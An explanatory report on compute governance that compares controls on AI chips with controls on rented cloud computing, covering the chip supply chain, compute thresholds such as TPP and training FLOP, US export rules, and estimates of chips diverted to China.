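# Compute governance: how controls on AI chips and controls on cloud computing differ, and what they share

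## What compute governance covers, from chip factory to rented computing time

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or "compute", that it needs. Developers use large amounts of compute to train an AI model, and additional compute to run the finished model for its users. Nearly all of this work happens on AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200. Data centres hold thousands of these chips. A government that wants to influence who builds powerful AI, or how they build it, can start by regulating the chips.

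A government can regulate compute in two ways. It can treat the chip as a physical good and make rules about who may manufacture it, buy it or ship it abroad, or about the features it must contain. Or it can treat the chip's computing power as a service and make rules for the companies that rent it out over a network, whose customers may live on a different continent from the machines they use. Policy writers call both approaches compute governance, and the easiest way to see why is to follow a single chip from its design to its last user.

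### The path of one chip

An AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 begins as a design. Nvidia owns the B200's design but has no factory of its own to make the chip. Few firms design AI chips on a large scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. The five designers in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which also include AMD and China's Huawei, account for the large majority of the total.

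Nvidia sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The B200's foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. According to the market research firm Counterpoint Research, TSMC had 75% of the foundry market for chips of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, against 6% for Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC. For advanced chips, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts TSMC's share at roughly 90% in 2020. The paper also notes that TSMC depends on a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML, for the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

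An AI processor is of little use without memory beside it that can supply data fast enough. Three companies make this high-bandwidth memory. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK Hynix had 50% of the revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (figures are rounded). TSMC mounts the processor and memory together using a process called CoWoS, and capacity for it has at times been as scarce as the chips. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reports that TSMC has raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month.

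The finished package then usually goes to a server assembler, which builds it into a server with other chips. One common Nvidia system holds eight. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that chip vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be an assembler that will never run the chip. So the designer's sales records are an imperfect guide to where its chips end up. Spending on the chips is still concentrated, with four or five customers accounting for about half of Nvidia's data centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures cited by Epoch AI.

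The server then travels to a data centre, where installation can take weeks or months. The chip now belongs to the company that will use it, most likely one of the five American "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centre fleets: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone held around a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together held just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips. It also excludes any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so a count of owners can miss a good deal of use.

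The last step is rental. The chip's owner, acting as a cloud provider, lets customers run their own computations on the chip remotely and typically bills them by the chip-hour. Some of the best-known AI companies rent chips this way. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

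Three companies lead the market for rented computing. According to the Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), customers spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, with 26% of the market going to Amazon Web Services, 19% to Microsoft Azure and 16% to Google Cloud. Only about a third of that spending was on AI services, so the shares are a rough guide to who rents out AI chips. Younger firms known as "neoclouds", such as CoreWeave and Nebius, have smaller shares. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports that Anthropic and SpaceX also entered Synergy's top ten that quarter, so a company can evidently be both a large customer and a large provider.

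### Where the chip stage ends and the cloud stage begins

The chip stage covers making, selling and shipping the physical chip, as well as the features its maker builds into it. The cloud stage begins when the chip's operator rents out its computing power. The customer gets remote access, which means using the chip over a network without possessing it.

A data centre firm in Malaysia might buy servers containing several thousand Nvidia chips and rent them out by the hour to a Malaysian bank, a Japanese carmaker and the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese software company. While the servers are on order, the firm is a buyer, and an American official worried about the chips will want to know whether the sale should go ahead. Once the servers are running, the firm is also a cloud provider, and the official will worry about its customers, none of which has bought a chip.

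The line between chips and cloud computing is not always clear in practice. Google designs AI chips, uses them for its own models, rents them out and has begun to sell them to other data centre operators. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some of its compute from neoclouds and then rents it on, so there may be two providers between a chip and its user. Epoch AI lists owners and users of the largest data centres separately because they can differ. For example, SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, and Anthropic uses it. Features that designers build into chips also blur the line, because they keep working after the chips enter a provider's data centre.

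Meta has no cloud division and keeps its chips for its own use. To cover companies like this, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, write about "compute providers" rather than cloud providers. They regard "cloud" as the name of a business model, while their term also covers a firm that supplies computing power to its own AI teams. Without the broader term, they argue, an AI company could escape the rules by declaring its use internal.

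How much a customer can do with a rented chip depends on the type of service. The industry distinguishes three:

- **Infrastructure as a service (IaaS)** is the rental of raw computing power. The customer installs its own software and decides what to run, including the training of a new model.
- **Platform as a service (PaaS)** adds a managed layer. The provider looks after the machines and supplies tools for building software or models, and the customer brings its own code or data.
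- **Software as a service (SaaS)** is a finished application, such as a chatbot. The customer can put questions to the model inside it but has no say over the chips underneath.

Heim and colleagues count IaaS as compute provision, along with PaaS offerings that leave customers enough freedom to decide how they use the hardware. They exclude SaaS because its customers only get access to a model that somebody else has already configured. In the Malaysian case, the Chinese subsidiary could train its own model under an IaaS contract, but under a SaaS contract it could only use what the firm offered. This distinction is sensible if the concern is who can train a powerful model. It is less obviously right if the concern is how people use existing models, because a SaaS customer may have access to a very capable one.

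### Why compute lends itself to control

The fullest case for governing AI through compute comes from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities and institutes. They argue first that compute matters a great deal to what AI can do. The compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months, growing about 350-million-fold in thirteen years, and developers kept paying for it because larger models kept proving more capable. They also argue that compute is unusually easy to govern, for four reasons.

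Compute is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, which was large when the paper was written, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the building that houses it needs permits and a power connection. OpenAI's fleet had reached 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025, according to the company. The paper notes that detection has limits. An operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who finds the building still does not know what the machines in it are doing.

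Compute is *excludable*, meaning that whoever has the chip can keep others from using it. Anyone who wants to run a computation on an AI chip must either possess one or rent time from somebody who does, and that person can always cut off the renter's access. While one customer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict. Anyone who has downloaded a published paper, for example, can copy it at almost no cost, even after the original has disappeared. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

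Compute is also *quantifiable*. An official can count chips and look up how many operations per second each can perform, whereas nobody has a good unit for the talent of a research team. But "compute" can refer to either the speed of a set of chips or the total number of operations used to train a model, so a rule has to specify which.

The fourth property is the *concentrated supply chain*, already visible in the figures for TSMC, ASML and the memory makers. A government therefore has only a few companies to watch. New suppliers are also slow to appear, since extreme ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

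The paper rates the other ingredients of AI on the same four properties. Compute scores "high" on all four, while data, algorithms and talent score "high" on none, and a finished model does so only for concentration. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the contrast between a physical object and a copyable file is hard to dispute.

Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate AI when people put it to use, as they do with most products, but doubt that these rules alone would be enough for the worst risks. Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it did, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, especially after a theft or a public release.

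### Three uses, at two stages

Sastry and colleagues group the ways a government could use compute governance under three headings: *visibility*, or knowing who is developing and using advanced AI; *allocation*, or influencing who gets the means to build it; and *enforcement*, or preventing and responding to rule violations. A government can pursue each of these through controls on chips and through controls on cloud computing.

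| Use | Example at the chip stage | Example at the cloud stage |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | A registry that records every transfer of a high-end chip | Reports from providers on customers that use very large amounts of compute |
| Allocation | Export controls that deny chips to buyers in certain countries | Free or subsidised computing time for universities |
| Enforcement | Physical limits on how many chips can work together | Refusal of service to a customer that lacks a required licence |

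Some of these measures are already in use, while others are only proposals. Export controls on AI chips have been US policy since October 2022, and the United States, Britain and the European Union have all put public money into shared machines for researchers. The chip registry and limits on chip-to-chip networking remain proposals. A registry would need foundries, assemblers and buyers to log each chip as it changed hands, and the proposal leaves open how to put an identifier on every chip cheaply without damaging it. Cloud providers can already refuse service by closing an account, but they would need a rule about when to do so. In the scheme that Heim and colleagues describe, the trigger could be a missing licence to develop the model in question.

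Some measures would cover both chips and rented computing time. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price, then sell them or lease time on them at whatever pace seemed safe. They acknowledge that this could give a great deal of power to the people running the reserve, and they disagree among themselves about which of the mechanisms they discuss, if any, would be a good idea.

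### How chips and cloud came under one label

Interest in compute as a policy tool predates the controls. Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, as among the first to draw attention to it. Cloud computing became part of the discussion because of a gap in the American rules of October 2022. Those rules stopped Chinese organisations from buying the most advanced AI chips, but left renting the same chips from a provider as a possible way around them.

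Several works from 2023, including two by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim and one by Heim, Tim Fist and Jordan Schneider, are the earliest that Sastry and colleagues cite for treating chip controls and cloud access together. Sastry and colleagues cite them for a know-your-customer duty, which would require cloud providers to establish who their customers are, much as banks do. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, included such a duty for foreign customers and a separate requirement that companies report large clusters of chips.

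The survey by Sastry and colleagues followed in February 2024 and grouped all of this, from chip factories to public supercomputers, under the name "compute governance". Heim was one of its lead authors. A month later, he and a different group of colleagues, including Egan and Fist, published their paper on compute providers. The label is largely the work of a small group, who turned to cloud computing because they had been thinking about chips.

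## Stating the aim and choosing what to measure

Officials have to decide what a control is for before they choose what to count, such as chips or operations, because a measure that suits one purpose can be nearly useless for another. For example, a company that runs a chatbot for millions of people may use more chips than a company that is training a dangerous new model, so a rule about training that relied on a count of chips could pick out the wrong company.

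### Four aims

One aim is to deny computing power to another state. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 limits the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the rule's stated purpose as stopping certain foreign actors from using computing power built on US technology to threaten American security. The rule comes from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes US export controls. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS listed weapons design, military planning and signals intelligence among the uses it feared. Because some of that work involves training AI models and some involves running them or doing conventional simulations, a government with this aim should care about all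 the computing power its rival can use.

A second aim is to find out who is training the largest models. President Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110, required developers to report models above a certain size, so the quantity to measure was the compute used to train each model.

Safety rules often start from training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than a certain amount of compute is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra obligations. Compute is a rough proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses this point to argue for compute thresholds, which a government can use to call for an audit before a training run starts.

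The fourth aim is to widen access, for example by giving university researchers free computing time. This requires setting a minimum amount of computing rather than a maximum. The organisers need to know how many hours each project received, on which chips, and whether that was enough to do the work.

A change of aim can also change the number a rule uses. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences to export some chips to China, which it had previously presumed it would refuse. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps shipments of each such product to China and Macau at 50% of the volume shipped to US customers. A ratio makes sense if the goal is to stay ahead of China rather than to keep it below a fixed level.

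### The speed of one chip

The US measure of a chip's speed is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

The formula includes a 2 because a multiply-accumulate operation, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third, counts as two operations by industry convention. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. AI chips work faster with shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length offsets this. BIS adopted the formula in 2023 after companies complained that its earlier measure relied on the word "operations" without defining it.

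The H100 shows how an exporter would do the calculation. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but this assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in the data. A US technical note reprinted by Gomsa (2026) requires the figure without sparsity, which is half as large according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, or about 989.5 trillion. The advertised figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the exporter just multiplies 989.5 by 16 to get a TPP of 15,832. The result is the same at 8 bits because the chip is twice as fast. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the exporter must use the highest score.

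BIS set its main threshold for controlled chips at 4,800 TPP, less than a third of the H100's TPP. Because buyers could get around a limit on single chips by combining many smaller ones, BIS added a second test, "performance density", which relates a chip's TPP to its area. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the strictest controls if its performance density is at least 5.92.

TPP also leaves out memory. The H100 and the newer H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has faster memory, so it runs large models better. The January 2026 policy therefore sets limits on both TPP (below 21,000) and memory bandwidth (below 6,500 gigabytes per second).

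The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records that an interagency group on export controls dropped an earlier measure of computer performance because it had not kept pace with computer design. The old formula scored cheap, widely available systems about the same as specialised high-performance machines.

### Capacity and operations

TPP describes one chip. Officials describe a data centre by its aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all its AI chips. Both figures measure equipment, which an inspector could in principle count on any given day. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, builds up over weeks or months. The difference is like that between a power station's capacity in kilowatts and the kilowatt-hours its customers pay for.

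The abbreviations FLOPS and FLOP are easy to confuse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that FLOPS measures processing speed, while thresholds for trained models use FLOP, a number of operations.

A seller knows a chip's TPP before shipping it, but training compute depends on how the chip is later used, and a chip in storage contributes none. Sastry and colleagues treat the two measures as complementary. A regulator that knows a cluster's capacity can work out whether the cluster could train a model above a given threshold, but not whether anyone has done so.

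The conversion needs two further facts, how long the chips run and how hard they work:

operations = aggregate TPP ÷ bit length × 1 trillion × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a real computation achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Heim and Egan (2023) assume 40% in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*.

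An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them are enough to exceed the remote-access rule's threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP. Together they have a peak speed of about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at 16 bits. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days.

Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10^26 operations. To reach that in the same 90 days, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the capacity. Heim and Egan estimate that a 60-day run would need at least 48,000. They also estimate that renting the chips for that run would cost at least $350 million at $5 per chip-hour, which implies about 70 million chip-hours. Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can readily estimate the most that a customer could have computed.

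These results depend on the assumed utilisation and bit length. At 30% utilisation, the 90-day run would take 120 days. If the developer trained in 8-bit arithmetic, the same H100s could perform twice as many operations, even though their TPP would not change. An official who converts between the units therefore has to state the bit length, the utilisation and the duration.

### Four thresholds side by side

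The four best-known thresholds use different units, and two no longer have legal force. The table converts each into a number of H100s, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation for the training thresholds.

| Threshold | What it counts | H100s needed to exceed it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations (US Executive Order 14110) | Compute used to train one model | About 32,500 for 90 days | Not in force since January 2025 |
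| 10^25 operations (EU AI Act) | Compute used to train one model | About 3,250 for 90 days | In force |
| 26.9 million TPP (US AI Diffusion Rule) | Chips supplied to one customer in a calendar year | About 1,700 | BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026 |
| 12 million aggregate TPP (US remote-access rule) | Capacity provided to companies from arms-embargoed countries | 758 | In force since 19 November 2026 |

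The training thresholds apply to developers of any nationality, whether they rent or buy their chips. Heim and Egan supported a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023 because it left out existing models and would cover the next generation. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations faces the extra European obligations but would not have had to report under the American rule. Neither threshold covers a government that fills a data centre with chips and uses them only to run existing models. Both also miss narrow models, such as those for military applications, that can be dangerous even though they need little compute.

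The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips across much of the world. It made an exception for small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance). According to JD Supra, this limit applied per calendar year, so a customer could have accumulated about 5,100 H100s over three years without exceeding it. The limit was expressed as computing capacity but in effect restricted the rate of purchases.

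The remote-access rule counts the computing power that a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, provides to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Such a company could cross the rule's threshold by renting 758 H100s to answer customers' questions, without training any models. A French or Indian company could rent 50,000 and stay outside the rule, provided it was not acting for a covered company. According to the National Law Review (2026), the rule's text also leaves out computing power rented from data centres inside the United States. These gaps would make little sense in a safety rule but are easier to defend if the aim is to deny computing power to particular states, although leaving out American data centres is awkward even then.

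WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes 12 million as notably low and predicts that it will affect more companies than the Diffusion Rule's allowance would have. The number is less than half that allowance, but it will not necessarily affect more companies, because the Diffusion Rule counted chips supplied to customers of many nationalities, while the new rule counts only access by companies from a short list of countries.

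How long a customer keeps the chips also matters. At 40% utilisation, chips with 12 million aggregate TPP would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about 13 months to reach the EU's 10^25. A company just below the capacity threshold could therefore, in just over a year, train a model that European law presumes to be risky.

### How the thresholds age

A fixed threshold becomes stricter as chips get faster. According to the National Law Review, exceeding 12 million aggregate TPP takes 758 H100s, but only 334 B200s or 223 B300s. Four of Nvidia's latest B300 racks are enough. Aggregate TPP already accounts for speed, so a customer cannot get more computing power under the limit by switching to newer chips. But the limit becomes smaller relative to what everyone else is using. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, more than 2,000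 times the threshold.

The other units have the same problem. A B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, eleven times the 4,800 at which BIS's main control begins, and consumer chips are improving too. BIS anticipated part of this problem in 2023 by exempting chips below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Reaching the training compute threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 14,300 B200s running for 90 days, instead of 32,500 H100s. No model had crossed that threshold in 2023, but any well-funded developer could now do so. OpenAI's entire 2025 fleet, at 40% utilisation, could perform that many operations in under two days.

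Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Dangerous models can then fall below a fixed threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 after about two years at the slowest rate, or seven months at the fastest. After about three and a half years at the slowest rate, or eleven months at the fastest, 758 H100s could train a model with that capability in 90 days. The paper concludes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if the trend continued until a single consumer chip was enough.

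Developers can also build on models that others have trained. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

Heavy use of compute to run models poses a different problem, because training thresholds do not count it. A model can often give better answers if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts at the same question. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model did more work per answer. The threshold regimes Ansari reviews, including the EU's, attach no obligations to this use of compute. Running models also accounts for a large share of total compute. *A Theory of Inference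 Compute Scaling* (2025) reports that running models uses about four times as much compute as training them, and forecasts that this ratio will rise.

Capacity measures work better here, because a chip counts towards aggregate total processing performance (TPP) whatever it is used for. For training thresholds, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a score that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the compute used to train the model and the compute used to run it. A tenfold increase in either would then add a fixed amount to the score. But somebody has to choose the weights, and the compute used per answer can change after the developer has released the model.

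Legislators can at least make thresholds easy to revise. The European Commission can update the AI Act's threshold through a delegated act rather than a new law. BIS is accepting comments on its remote-access rule until 19 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But regulators must still decide which way to move a threshold. Faster chips are a reason to raise it, so that it does not cover more and more ordinary users, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends testing what models can do at each level of compute and adjusting the threshold to match. A safety regulator could use those results directly, but they would be less useful to an export official trying to limit a rival's total computing power, because that power also depends on how many copies of a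 model the rival can run.

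## Controlling who may make and buy AI chips

A limit such as 4,800 TPP (total processing performance) works only if someone checks shipments against it, and under US law the seller usually does this. In its rule on chipmaking equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) called corporate compliance "the keystone of effective controls". BIS decides on licences and investigates violations, but it depends heavily on companies to screen their own customers.

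### What an exporter has to check

Suppose an American server maker receives an order for Nvidia B200 servers from a data centre firm in Malaysia. The company first classifies the goods. BIS publishes a list of sensitive products, each with a code, and puts advanced AI chips under 3A090 and the servers that contain them under 4A090. The B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it clearly falls under 3A090. For a weaker chip, the company would also have to calculate its performance density.

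The exporter needs a licence if the destination is China, another arms-embargoed country, or a country in either of two broader groups that BIS lists for national security or missile proliferation reasons. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the remote-access rule of November 2026 restored the requirement for all these groups and added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

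The exporter then checks the buyer and whoever owns it. If the Malaysian firm's ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen, the sale needs a licence wherever the servers are going. The exporter also needs a licence to sell to anyone on the Entity List, BIS's register of organisations that it believes act against US security or foreign policy interests. However, according to the National Law Review, a buyer with an American headquarters or parent is exempt from the five-country requirement, as long as the exporter sends BIS a monthly report on the parties, their parents, the product, its TPP and the quantity.

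Some uses require a licence even if the product and the buyer would not. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a guide to these laws from the think tank CSIS, gives as examples work on weapons of mass destruction and the production of advanced chips in China. The remote-access rule added certain cloud services to these uses. An exporter that notices a "red flag" has to investigate. If doubts remain, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) expects the exporter to ask for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

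BIS and other departments judge each application under a stated policy. A "presumption of denial" means they generally refuse. For the five newly listed countries, they decide case by case, considering how well the country's own export controls work and how closely it cooperates with BIS. The exporter must keep its records for five years, whatever the outcome.

The duties continue after delivery. If the Malaysian firm resells the servers, US law treats a sale to a company in Thailand as a "reexport" and a sale to another company in Malaysia as an "in-country transfer". Both can require a licence, so the Malaysian firm has to make the same checks as the original exporter, though it may have much less to lose by skipping them.

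### Chips made outside the United States

TSMC makes the B200 in Taiwan, and an assembler could build it into a server and sell it in Asia without the chip entering the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls such sales through the foreign direct product rule. Broadly, the rule covers a foreign-made chip above the performance thresholds if the chip, or the main equipment in the factory that made it, is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software. BIS considers it extremely challenging to make such a chip without American technology, software or tools, so a seller in Taipei has to make much the same checks as one in California.

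The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced AI chips in October 2022, for chips going to China. The rule now applies worldwide, and a chip stays under US control after a foreign company builds it into a board or server. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the approach to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American chips. According to CSIS, chips made with American machines also count as American, which covers effectively every chip.

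Such a broad claim gives foreign companies a reason to avoid American parts. In comments on the October 2022 rules, companies warned that customers would "design out" US products and that the controls would become ineffective. In its 2023 reply, the Bureau of Industry and Security promised to focus on militarily important capabilities, consider how easily a buyer could replace a product, and give companies in allied countries time to adapt. These changes reduce but do not remove the incentive to switch.

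No American ally has a real equivalent of the rule. Most base their controls on international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which includes Russia, requires consensus and can take up to three years to add a product. Allies can also act under national law, as the Netherlands and Japan did for chipmaking equipment in 2023. CSIS concludes that weak enforcement and reluctance explain the allies' slower pace as much as any lack of legal powers.

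### Controls on factories and chipmaking equipment

A ban on selling AI chips to China would not work for long if Chinese factories could make equivalents. The October 2022 rules therefore also restricted chipmaking equipment and required a licence for almost any American help with advanced chip production in China. BIS counted a factory as advanced if it made, among other things, processors at 16 nanometres or below. The December 2024 rule extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory.

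Equipment controls still allow a good deal of trade with China. ASML, the Dutch lithography company, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to the journalist Maggie Eastland. She reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the Match Act, would direct US officials to negotiate tighter equipment controls with allies and then impose them beyond US borders. It would also require companies like ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted machines in China.

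A Chinese designer could also obtain controlled chips by ordering them from a foundry, or chip factory, in Taiwan and misdescribing them. The foundry cannot always tell from a design how fast the finished chip will be, and its contract may prevent it from studying the design. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, that found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

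In January 2025 BIS dealt with this by reversing the burden of proof. A foundry must now presume that certain advanced processors are controlled AI chips, whatever the customer claims. There were three main ways to overcome the presumption:

- BIS has placed the designer on a list of approved companies.
- The designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or a listed partner country, has no parent in an arms-embargoed country, and agrees to supply information that the foundry passes on to BIS.
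- A trusted foundry or an approved packaging company vouches for the characteristics of the finished chip.

The remote-access rule narrowed the third route for designers from the restricted country groups and the five newly listed countries. Some friendly countries are affected too. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot use the second route, so those without approved status face immediate disruption. BIS had also planned to make designers apply for approved status from April 2026, but it postponed that deadline (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

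### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rules barred China from buying the fastest AI chips, but Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers slightly slower ones, which BIS later judged "nearly comparable" for training AI models. These chips stayed legal to sell to China for a year, long enough for a company to build up a useful supply. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly used one of them, the H800, to train its R1 model. American technology shares fell sharply after R1's release in January 2025.

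In October 2023 BIS lowered the thresholds to cover those chips and extended the licence requirement to many more countries. It also introduced the headquarters test. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could previously buy chips as a Singaporean customer, but now faced the same restrictions as its parent. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the test did not stop the same subsidiary from renting chips.

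Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before BIS began requiring a licence in April 2025. The US government lifted the H20 restrictions that July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports.

The largest relaxation concerned the H200. The Trump administration announced on 8 December 2025 that it would allow sales to China, and BIS published the terms in January 2026. The Federal Register (2026) sets out what an exporter has to certify, in addition to the 50% cap on volume:

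- The sale will not delay orders from American customers or take foundry capacity away from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' specifications.
- The Chinese buyer will check its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

The exporter must also list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The relaxation applies only to direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company might therefore receive H200s in Shenzhen, while its subsidiary in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, add that sending the chips through an American laboratory allowed Washington to collect a 25% tariff. They doubt that the safeguards would work, because American officials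 can do little to check how a company in China uses its chips.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped. If the approved chips had all been H200s, delivering them would have added more than 40% to the computing power that Epoch AI's estimates imply China had at the end of 2025.

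Washington can block chip sales to China by refusing licences, but it cannot ensure that licensed sales go ahead. American conditions made it difficult to ship licensed H200s, and China was also reluctant to buy them. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approved some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum quantity of Chinese chips. By November Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s.

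Congress may take some of these decisions away from BIS. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the bills attached to the defence package, would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, Eastland reports.

### How many chips reached China anyway

Diversion means moving a lawfully exported chip on to a forbidden user or place. The people involved hide it, so any estimate of how many chips are diverted has to rely on indirect evidence.

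Criminal cases provide some of the most detailed figures, though these are still allegations. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers made by Supermicro, an American company. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* distinguishes the roughly $2.5 billion worth of servers that an intermediary allegedly bought over two years from the shipments that prosecutors specifically trace to China, which were worth at least $510 million and took place over a few weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* describes a Taiwanese case involving 130 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached China.

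Customs records suggest a larger trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggled AI chips could account for the difference, though customs services sometimes classify the same goods differently. C4ADS, a research organisation, searched trade records for individual shipments and found 50, worth about $13.4 million. This figure is a minimum rather than an estimate of the total.

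Researchers have also found evidence of controlled chips inside China. Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' stock claims implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered these figures unreliable.

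Epoch AI combined much of this evidence in the most detailed public estimate. It first added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, which came to the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, made up almost 90% of that. Epoch AI then lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a final estimate of about 530,000.

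Epoch AI made a second estimate of about 700,000 by multiplying the likely number of Chinese resellers by the number of chips each might sell, with an allowance for sales that bypassed resellers. It then combined the two estimates into a central estimate of 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
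| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

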